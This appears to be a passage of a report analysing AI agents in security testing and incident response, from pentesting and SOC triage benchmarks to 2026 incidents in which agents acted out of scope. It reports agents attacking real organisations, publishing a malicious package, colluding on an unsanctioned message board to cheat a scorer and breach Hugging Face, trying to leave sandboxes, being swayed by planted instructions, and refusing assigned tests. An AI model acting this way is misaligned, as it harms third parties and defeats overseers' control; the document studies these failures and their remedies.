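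Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero because they refused the assignment, so their scores don't measure skill. ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on the scaffold, and an operator can't rely on refusals to prevent misuse.

### False findings that passed the check

The triage module first checks that a submission describes a plausible vulnerability, is in scope and isn't a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the vulnerability. A submission that fails either step goes back to the supervisor with an explanation. If it passes both, the module rates the vulnerability's severity and writes the report.

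Even after this check, six of ARTEMIS's 22 submissions (27%) were false and one was a duplicate. The false share was 18% for the mixed-model configuration and 36% for the GPT-5 one. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, one was false and one was a duplicate.

Lin and colleagues say that triage greatly reduces false findings, but they don't report how many it rejected and never ran ARTEMIS without it, so their results show only that many errors got through.

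In one of these errors, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned the standard code for a successful request, but the server had only sent back the login page. If the triage module repeated the request and looked at the same code, it would have wrongly confirmed the login. A better check would look for something that only a logged-in user could see.

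Reproducing a finding also helps little when the observation is correct but harmless. Three of the GPT-5 configuration's four false findings concerned web applications or status pages that anyone could open. The module could confirm that the pages loaded, but whether that was a vulnerability depended on what the university meant to make public. This kind of error can't be caught by comparing the submission with a known answer, as a false flag in a CTF challenge can.

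In Security Boulevard's article, an executive at Bugcrowd, which organises security testing by human researchers, similarly argued that false findings would require human review and that such systems "function best with humans in the loop". The study supports the need for review, but it doesn't show whether human guidance during the run would have improved the results, because the watchers were there to stop the agents, not to help them.

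### When the agent couldn't use the screen

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that lets people control a computer from a web page. Anyone who opened the page could use the computer. ARTEMIS couldn't operate a web page visually. It looked up known flaws in TinyPilot online, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on without finding the open console.

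The false login had a similar cause. A person would have seen the login page reappear, while ARTEMIS had to infer what had happened from the text of the server's reply.

The command line was sometimes an advantage, though. Six professionals found a default password on one of the university's Dell server-management pages. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both ARTEMIS configurations reached the page from the command line and got in.

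Each group therefore missed a weakness because of its tools. Lin and colleagues expect agents that can operate a graphical interface to overcome many of these limits. An agent with both kinds of access might have found both weaknesses, but the researchers didn't test one.

### What hints changed

To test whether ARTEMIS could find vulnerabilities it had missed, the researchers directed the GPT-5 configuration at four that professionals had found. They gave it five levels of help, ranging from detailed hints to only the host's name, with one attempt of up to two hours at each level.

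| Vulnerability | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Host only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open email relay | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| SQL injection | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Open remote console | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

ARTEMIS found the target in seven of the 12 attempts with low to high hints, but in only one of the eight with less help. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty is recognising vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them. Bouchari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about web challenges.

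ARTEMIS found the remote console vulnerability with only the host's name and missed it with the most detailed hints, which suggests that luck played a large part. (According to the paper's text, ARTEMIS instead found it with medium and high hints.) In either case, ARTEMIS found it without a graphical interface, so lacking one made the vulnerability harder, but not impossible, to spot.

Finding other problems often seems to have distracted the agent. In one attempt at the SQL injection, it submitted six other findings and never found the target. It tended to report a minor problem and leave the host, whereas the best professionals were more likely to keep looking after a first success. Telling the agent to keep investigating a host after the first finding might help, but it would then cover fewer hosts.

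### Whether the agents stayed in scope

Lin and colleagues observed no out-of-scope or unsafe action by any tester. Contact with any system outside the listed subnets, including cloud providers and other parts of the university, would have counted as out of scope. Their definition of unsafe actions included causing outages, locking accounts, permanently damaging data and attempting to deceive people.

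This is more meaningful than good behaviour in a sealed container, but two clean runs of ARTEMIS are too few to estimate how often it would cross a boundary. Even if 78% of its runs contained an out-of-scope action, two runs in a row would be clean about 5% of the time. Including the 20 hint trials in the same calculation lowers the 78% to about 13%, though those trials were much shorter and each targeted a single host.

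The researchers also don't say how reliably the watchers would have noticed a problem. A student following up to eight sub-agents at once could easily have missed a harmful command. The IT department's logs were a second safeguard, but they were probably better for spotting connections to the wrong host than for telling whether an action on the right host was harmful.

People watched ARTEMIS the whole time it worked and could have stopped it at any moment, so the clean record applies to supervised agents. Jones, one of the study's leaders, writes on the website of Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, that ARTEMIS worked for ten hours "without human oversight", though it was only human help that the agent lacked.

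### How far one network generalizes

Jones argues that the study shows existing benchmarks underestimate what agents can do on real networks. The valid findings partly support this, since ARTEMIS discovered serious weaknesses on a network not built for testing. But the conditions were easier than his description of the network as hardened suggests, because the IT department knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that its defences would otherwise have blocked. An agent that scans thousands of hosts and probes several at once might do much worse if defenders reacted.

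The time limit may also have favoured the agents. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, which gives testers time to study a system and return to earlier leads. ARTEMIS could run longer too, but the study doesn't show whether it would keep finding serious problems.

The professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, most of which were each found by only one or two people, so a different group of ten might have produced a quite different ranking. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests. They propose building copies of the environment so that researchers could run each agent many times and remove one of its components at a time.

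## Agent designs for investigating and responding to attacks

A false finding from ARTEMIS took someone time to check. In defence, a mistake can lead to a missed intrusion, a false accusation or a working server being cut off from the network. An agent's job determines which of these it can cause. Some agents only read evidence and report what happened. Others recommend a response, such as passing an alert to an analyst, and a few carry out the response themselves. Accuracy at one of these jobs is weak evidence of accuracy at the others.

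### How the evidence reaches the model

*CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared agent designs for investigating attacks. Each agent receives a network capture, a recording of the data packets sent between an attacker and a service. It has to name the service, find the vulnerability's number in the public CVE catalogue, judge whether the attack succeeded and write a report. The task doesn't include recommending a response or changing anything on the network.

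The comparison used 20 staged attacks, of which 14 succeeded and six failed because the service was patched or the weak component was disabled. The network captures ranged from 12 to almost 10,000 packets. They were easier to read than most real captures because they were unencrypted and contained only the attacker's exchanges with the service.

The simplest design is a single agent that starts with a list of all the packets. Each line gives a packet's number, time, protocol and a short description, and the agent can open packets one at a time to see their contents. On a large capture, the list alone can exceed the context window. The agent also has to decide where to look before it has read any packets, and each one it opens lengthens its history. The agent averaged 18 of the 25 allowed steps and used all 25 on the largest captures. It could name the service only in the eight easiest incidents,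 and in five of those the packet list already contained the answer.

The other two designs start with a much shorter list of connections, or flows, and have a sub-agent read the packets:

- In the Tshark Expert design, the main agent asks for what it wants in plain language. The sub-agent looks up the manual for tshark, a program that reads captures, then writes and corrects the commands and returns a short summary.
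- In the Flow Reporter design, the sub-agent goes through every unencrypted flow before the main agent starts. It returns one structured report on the service and its version, the relevant events, any suspicious activity and signs of whether the attack worked. The main agent then has only this report and a web search tool.

All three designs store notes in a database outside the context window. They also use the same search tool, which reads the top ten results and condenses them into one report.

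### Accuracy by design

Fumero and colleagues ran each design three times on each incident with GPT-4o. The first row shows an earlier single agent without the new memory and search tool:

| Design | Service named | CVE identified | Outcome judged correctly | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single agent | 42% | 14% | 13% | – |
| Single agent | 45% | 28% | 47% | 18.1 |
| Tshark Expert | 58% | 35% | 48% | 11.3 |
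| Flow Reporter | 67% | 45% | 62% | 5.5 |

The Flow Reporter was the most accurate design and cost about a quarter less than the single agent. Fumero and colleagues conclude that specialised sub-agents are essential, but the Flow Reporter's two agents hardly cooperate, since the sub-agent runs once, at the start, and the main agent can't query it. The Tshark Expert design, in which two agents do cooperate, identified the correct CVE in only four more runs out of 60 than the single agent. The Flow Reporter's larger gain probably came from ensuring that every connection was read.

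The Tshark Expert's problem was coordination. The main agent often made vague requests, such as to explore the web traffic, and got vague answers. In one run on an attack against an Apache web server, the sub-agent noticed the server's version, and the main agent searched for that version and found the right CVE. In another run on the same attack, the sub-agent missed the version, so the main agent searched for a general description of the attack, got results about many unrelated products and blamed a Cisco firewall product. It correctly concluded that the attack had succeeded, but anyone acting on its report would have patched the wrong product.

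Fumero and colleagues then tried the Flow Reporter with five other models. GPT-5 identified the CVE in 68% of runs, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did so in 67% and 63%. Of the full improvement from 14% to 68%, 14 percentage points came from better memory and search, 17 from changing how evidence reached the model, and 23 from using a newer model. As with PentestGPT v2, this split depends partly on the order in which the changes were made.

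The models also failed in different ways once they had the evidence. GPT-4o searched the web in 95% of runs, but its last search returned the right CVE in only 54%. Llama 4 Maverick's searches returned it in 80% of runs, but the model chose a similar but wrong entry in 30% of those cases. OpenAI's o3 searched in only half its runs and otherwise relied on memory.

### What the summaries lose

The Flow Reporter's main agent can't return to the capture, so it can't recover anything the sub-agent leaves out. The scaffold also cuts long captures to fit the context window before the sub-agent reads them. It divides a fixed budget of tokens among the flows in proportion to the square root of their length. Suppose the budget is 26,000 tokens and three flows contain 40,000, 2,500 and 100. Their square roots are 200, 50 and 10, so the longest flow gets 20,000 tokens and the two short ones fit completely.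 The sub-agent then sees the first and last 10,000 tokens of the long flow, but not the 20,000 in between.

Cutting only the middle of long sessions preserves short flows, which might contain the attack, and the openings and endings of sessions, where services often identify themselves. But it would also remove an attacker's request in the middle of a long session.

The summaries also cover what the two sides sent but not how the connection behaved, such as the abrupt resets that Fumero and colleagues describe during an attack on a remote login. In two incidents involving the messaging server ActiveMQ, the attacker left only faint traces in a telnet session. The main agent overlooked the session and never identified the CVE. The Tshark Expert could have asked for a closer look at the same traffic but also missed the clues.

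### Successful attacks reported as failures

The Flow Reporter judged the attack's outcome correctly 62% of the time with GPT-4o and 78% with GPT-5. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always answered "the attack succeeded" would be right 70% of the time.

The direction of the errors matters more, because a defender who is told that an attack failed may stop investigating. Fumero and colleagues report both the agent's accuracy and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which together imply how the errors were distributed. With GPT-4o, the Flow Reporter recognised all 18 failed attacks but missed 23 of the 42 successful ones. With GPT-5, it again recognised all 18 failed attacks but missed 13 of the successful ones. Fumero and colleagues noticed that the single agent tended to answer "unsuccessful" when it lacked evidence, and the Flow Reporter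 may have done the same.

### Ten newer incidents and a forgotten password

Fumero and colleagues chose the design and compared the models on the same 20 incidents, so a second set of ten attacks, using vulnerabilities published in 2025, is a fairer test. On this set, the Flow Reporter with GPT-5 correctly identified the service in nine attacks, the CVE in eight and the outcome in nine. The headline accuracy of 80% is the share of CVEs identified, and with ten incidents it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The team ran only the winning design on this set, so the results don't add to the comparison between designs.

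Fumero and colleagues also gave the agent ten captures of ordinary browsing, and it correctly found no attack in eight. In the other two, a researcher had typed several wrong passwords to imitate a forgetful user, and the agent reported possible password guessing. They count this as an accurate observation, which it is, as long as a person reads the report and asks the user. If another program automatically locked every account the agent flagged, it would lock out users who had only forgotten their passwords.

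With only its instructions changed, the agent also analysed ten recordings of computers infected with malware, which did include normal background traffic. It correctly identified the infected computer and its user in nine. This suggests the design can handle some noise, though these recordings also came from a controlled environment.

### What the readers rated

Twenty-five volunteers rated the agent's o3 and DeepSeek R1 reports on four of the 2025 incidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average scores were 4.33 for completeness, 4.23 for usefulness and 4.31 for logical coherence. The volunteers slightly preferred DeepSeek R1 and found o3 overconfident on most of the incidents.

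The paper's abstract calls the volunteers experts, but 12 of the 25 rated their own forensic expertise as low and only five rated it as high. All four reports came from investigations that the agent had completed successfully, so the ratings show that people like the agent's correct reports, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. The report that blamed a Cisco product would have been a good test, because it followed a clear line of reasoning from real evidence to a false conclusion.

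### Deciding which alerts to dismiss

An investigation like CyberSleuth's starts after someone has decided that an incident is worth investigating. In a security operations centre (SOC), that decision is called triage. Detection software produces a stream of alerts, most of them harmless, and an analyst closes each one or escalates it for closer study. An agent that does triage recommends a response, but closing an alert is often final in practice because nobody looks at it again.

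*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts raised during a four-day simulated attack on a company network. The attack caused 225 of the alerts. The agent received one alert at a time and had to search the network's logs for the surrounding evidence. All five designs used the same model and search tools. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

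The logs showed three recurring problems:

- The agents treated an empty search as evidence of innocence. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.
- Reviewing their own work made two of the designs worse. One corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but overturned 79 correct ones. The other, which wrote itself checking questions, corrected 25 and overturned 132. They mostly reinterpreted the evidence they already had.
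- The agents investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before a dismissal.

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, a team of four agents, to address these problems. The first agent decides what evidence to collect, the second runs the searches, and the first then commits to a written verdict. A third agent, with a separate context, challenges the verdict. The fourth acts as judge. It requires stronger evidence for a dismissal than for an escalation and can order another round of searches. All the evidence stays in a record that the agents can add to but not edit.

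AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the other designs escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, so every other design escalated fewer alerts than there were attacks. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA's extra escalations as a tradeoff for catching more attacks, but the tradeoff was very small. The published figures imply that AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts and only about 12 harmless ones.

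The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. This result differs sharply from those of the agents that reviewed themselves, and it suggests that a reviewer needs its own context and the ability to ask for more evidence. The separate effect of each feature is unclear.

The mix of alerts limits what these results can show. Two detection rules, both for rejected web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have outperformed AIDA, missing 2.2% of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody would know to write that program in advance, and on many networks the same rules also fire on harmless mistakes. But in this test, agents rarely had to distinguish an attack from harmless activity that triggered the same rule, which is much of what makes triage hard.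 Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining administrator rights, so an agent could miss the most serious stage of the attack and still catch over 99% of the attack alerts.

Attacks are also much rarer in practice. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day and ten of them come from attacks. At its error rates, AIDA would escalate nearly all ten, along with about 117 harmless alerts. An analyst could probably handle that many, but a program that isolated a host after every escalation would cut off many healthy machines.

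### Recommending a full response

Planning the cleanup after an intrusion is harder than deciding whether an alert deserves attention. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised servers, along with alerts and scan results, and asked for a report on each intrusion and a plan to repair the damage. No model found and planned a fix for every problem on any server. The agents reliably handled problems that an alert had flagged but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had triggered no alert. A plan based on a report that misses those intrusions could leave the attacker with a way back in.

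*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that simulates the consequences of several responses before choosing one, and revises its theory of the attack when the real result differs from its prediction. On published incident logs, it recovered up to 23% faster than leading general models. This figure measures speed, and a fast recovery can still interrupt systems that were never infected.

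### Isolating the wrong host

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, counted wrong actions directly. The agent defends a simulated network for up to 15 steps while an attacker moves from a phishing email to stolen data. It can search logs and read emails, but it can also isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account. The test compares four models in the same scaffold, so it shows how often agents act wrongly but can't show which design would prevent it. Each model played 40 episodes:

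| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of acting episodes with an error | First containment (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

The models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often contained harmless targets as well. They took about four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. Depending on the model, 46% to 63% of containment actions came before the agent had looked up any trusted evidence about the target.

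Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it made a wrong containment in only 45% of episodes. Much of that advantage came from acting less often. It contained nothing in 15 episodes, and the scoring system doesn't penalise an agent for letting the attacker continue. It made an error in 72% of the episodes where it did act, about the same rate as DeepSeek.

The overall score also obscures the damage. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, so an agent that isolates one infected server and one healthy server scores higher than one that does nothing. GPT-5.2 scored higher overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite making errors in nearly twice as many episodes.

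A defender also has to read material the attacker wrote. Barnes planted instructions in emails and logs to trick the agent into acting on the wrong target. Obvious commands rarely worked, but instructions that fitted the context of the investigation affected the agent's actions in 15% to 25% of cases.

How cautious an agent should be about isolating a host depends on the host. If p is the chance that the host is compromised, L the loss from leaving a compromised host connected and D the damage from isolating a healthy one, isolation is worthwhile when p is greater than D ÷ (D + L). Suppose L is $100,000. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $500, the threshold is about 0.5%. For an order system whose interruption costs $50,000, it is about 33%. An agent that reads the evidence perfectly but doesn't know what a server is for can't make this decision well. OpenSec counts every wrongly isolated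 host the same, regardless of what the host is used for.

Dividing the work among agents doesn't necessarily help, because the agent with the right evidence may lack the authority to act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test incident in which a team of agents isolated the wrong remote-access gateway. The analyst agent had found the right one in its own records, told the lead agent about the conflict and asked it to isolate that gateway instead. The lead refused to change the target and told the analyst to record its objection. The team still scored 0.71. The scaffold could have required the lead to resolve the conflict over evidence before the isolation became final, much as AIDA's judge must answer a challenge before it closes an alert.

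According to Nie and colleagues, researchers across the field have generally built agents that can act but haven't yet limited the agents' authority or made their behaviour easy to audit.

### What analysts asked for and which decisions they kept

Evidence from working SOCs is scarce. Nath, Huang and colleagues note in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (2026) that vendors increasingly market autonomous products to SOCs, while researchers know little about how practitioners use them. According to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), practitioners in earlier studies consistently saw AI as a way to help analysts, not replace them.

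*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 during their normal work between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common request, at 31%, was for help with a command, usually to explain what a command found during an investigation would do. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about code and scripts. Most conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one question had only two or three.

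Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of their questions. Among the 950 or so questions about commands, the figure was 3%, and those requests came from just seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and explanations and preferred to make the decision themselves. They recommend that tools show the relevant log entries by default and leave out the verdict.

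The setup may explain part of this preference, though. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It would often have lacked the information for a good verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one. It also couldn't isolate a host or close an alert, so analysts had to make those decisions whatever they preferred. They might make quite different requests of an agent like AIDA, which searches the logs itself.

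GPT-4 also influenced decisions that it wasn't asked to make. Its explanations of commands often included the likely intent and pointed out suspicious behaviour. For example, an analyst who asks only what a command does may learn that it looks like an attempt to log in without a password, which is most of what they need to judge whether it is malicious. Singh and colleagues had no data on whether the analysts' decisions became faster or more accurate, so the study can't show whether this influence helped.

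Use was also very uneven among the analysts, who were volunteers. One asked around 600 of the questions. Thirteen stopped within two months, most without any sign of frustration, but one left after two wrong answers in a row and another immediately after GPT-4 refused a request. Others kept using GPT-4 for months despite errors.

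## Out-of-scope actions during security tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents in several security tests acted against real organisations without authorisation. When a model in OpenSec isolated the wrong host, it affected only a simulation.

### AISI's 122 runs with open internet access

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, asking the agents to break in and retrieve a flag. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

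In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases this was only because people were vigilant.

OpenAI (2026), which developed one of the models, reports that the prompt listed the networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the task's limits. Agents also acted out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

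Willison (2026), who writes about language models, found the incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and disabled classifiers. Those conditions made the actions possible, but AISI identified no unsanctioned action in the other 112 runs under the same conditions. AISI didn't vary either condition, so it couldn't measure how much each contributed.

### From counts to rates

Ten of 122 runs (8.2%) included an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Those counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 was more likely to act out of scope, because the rates also depend on how many times AISI ran each model.

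AISI also gives the number of runs for these two models, which makes it possible to calculate rates:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found, and Sol's run reused an access token left by another developer's agent. Some later actions might not have happened without the earlier ones. The rates also combine results from two networks and from both correct and faulty prompts, which may not have been spread evenly across the models. The five other models averaged only about nine runs each, too few to conclude that any of them would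 reliably stay in scope.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In late July, Anthropic searched its old cyber evaluations for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity.

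Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's 8.2% because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's total includes runs in which Claude might have obtained it.

All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In three of the incidents, the agent went looking elsewhere after failing to complete the task as intended:

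- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the correct target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its user data and deleted an account. Three other runs attacked the same company.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It broke into another organisation's system before recognising that the company was real and stopping.
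- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into an outside system.

In the fourth incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them to access a security company's database.

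OpenAI reports a similar incident in Irregular's tests. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Models from two developers made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the test environment was an important cause.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised this view in September, after further analysis showed that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. During its run, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% to be from real systems.

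Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation works even when the model misjudges its situation, and a prompt that describes the environment incorrectly can contribute to that misjudgement.

### The message board at OpenAI

During an internal OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, many agents acting at once broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board.

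One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents developed a general way to cheat at ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheats. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The scoring method seems to have shaped the agents' behavior. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the board's activity concerned "impossible" challenges and ways to trick the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. An independent check on flags can catch false claims of success, but it doesn't stop an agent from attacking the checker. The agent therefore must not have access to the checker or to any information that would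 help deceive it.

OpenAI had intended most agents to work in isolation, but it also let agents use a shared internal service for installing software. Anthropic's simplified reconstruction of the incident places the message board inside such a service. Blocking internet access therefore doesn't isolate agents from one another if they can all write to the same internal system.

When agents can communicate, a sandbox escape that few would find alone can spread to many. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they can't communicate, about one will escape on average. The chance that at least one finds a way out is about 70%, and if the agents share a board, that agent can tell all the others.

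People had an early chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using the board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The three sets of events had these conditions in common or in contrast:

| Condition | AISI's July runs | Anthropic's incidents | Hugging Face incident |
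|---|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Internet open on purpose | Internet open by mistake | Isolation intended, with a shared internal service |
| Difficulty with the task | Some prompts wrongly implied there was no permitted solution | Intended route failed in three of four incidents | Agents worked on "impossible" challenges |
| Contact between agents | Public messages and reusable accounts | No coordination found | Shared message board |
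| How the problem came to light | General security alert on the fourth day | Later search of transcripts | Early alert, but the evaluation continued |

Investigators learned about these conditions afterwards, and none of the organisations designed its test to compare them, so readers can use the table to identify possible causes to test but not to rank them.

### Experiments that varied the conditions

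Anthropic later tested some possible causes by replaying transcripts from a chosen point. Its researchers edited what the model had just read, let the model continue, and used another language model to judge what the first model did.

One experiment inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without this message. When the message was the last item in its context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

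This may help explain why the scope in AISI's prompt wasn't enough. A rule at the start of a long run could compete with thousands of lines of later text. The remedy might be to repeat the scope throughout the run, as ARTEMIS did when it wrote a new prompt for each sub-agent. But Mythos 5 continued in one replay out of ten even when the reminder was recent, so repeating the scope doesn't replace blocking the connection.

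The content of the message also mattered. The next table shows how often Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's system in replays, either to read public pages and data or to do something more aggressive:

| Change to the transcript | Any interaction | More aggressive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% | 17% |
| Notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
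| Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real but assumed that the challenge's organisers had arranged access, so evidence about authorisation had a large effect and further evidence that the company was real had almost none. Moderate evidence that the system was real didn't change Mythos 5's actions either. At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the out-of-scope action in about 45% of replays. When the output explicitly reported a connection to a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route.

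Anthropic also tested telling the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that began near the point where the target disappeared, the model always ended the task within four turns. In replays that began later, after the model had started to consider whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of these replays. An agent that can report a broken task therefore has less reason to look for another target, and the option seems to help most if the agent uses it early.

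These experiments are much better evidence about causes than the incidents are, because only the edited text differed between conditions. Their main weakness is that each replay started partway through a run, after the model had committed to certain ideas, so the effects might be different in a new run. Each set of replays is also based on a single transcript.

### Greater capability and more unsafe actions

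AISI's July runs involved real targets. In September, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, inserting malicious code into software that other people install. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the simulated targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

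Completing such an attack takes both a decision to attempt it and the skill to succeed:

Rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt

The gap in completion rates could come from a difference in skill or from a difference in how often each model decided to attack. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in about 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, and skill would explain the whole gap. If both instead succeeded in 60% of attempts, Astra would have tried in about 49% of runs and Sol in about 11%, and the decision to attack would explain the whole gap. Astra is certainly stronger at security work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it improved on Sol at easy, medium and hard challenges and discovered several vulnerabilities that Sol had not.

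An agent that can find an undocumented weakness in its assigned target can probably also find one in a neighbouring system outside the scope. A persistent agent runs for longer, which gives it more chances both to solve the task and to cross a boundary. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

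In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent found the real company only after more than 1,800 actions, so the 50-step limit in Bouchari and colleagues' experiment would have ended the run long before then. A limit that short would also prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks, including most attacks on large networks.

However, a more capable model doesn't have to be less safe. In a simulated challenge whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Mythos 5.1, its more capable successor, did so in 33%, and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In another test, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, while the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%. The exact percentages in the first test deserve caution because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model took a severely harmful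 action in that test, it had also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

OpenAI's own tests likewise suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. This seems to contradict AISI's result, but the tests were different, and a model may stay within a clear boundary around one target yet cross a less obvious one during a long task. An operator therefore can't rely on a single score for staying in scope, especially if the test didn't resemble the intended work.

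### Changes and the evidence for them

AISI is adding the detailed network controls already used in its other evaluations to its simulated networks. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. These changes address conditions present in July, but AISI has not reported testing their effect. The September simulation protected real people whatever the agents did, but it can't show how an agent would behave with controlled access to the real internet.

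Anthropic has set security requirements for outside testers, strengthened its test environments and added monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox. It reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic built the monitors after the incidents and knew what they needed to catch.

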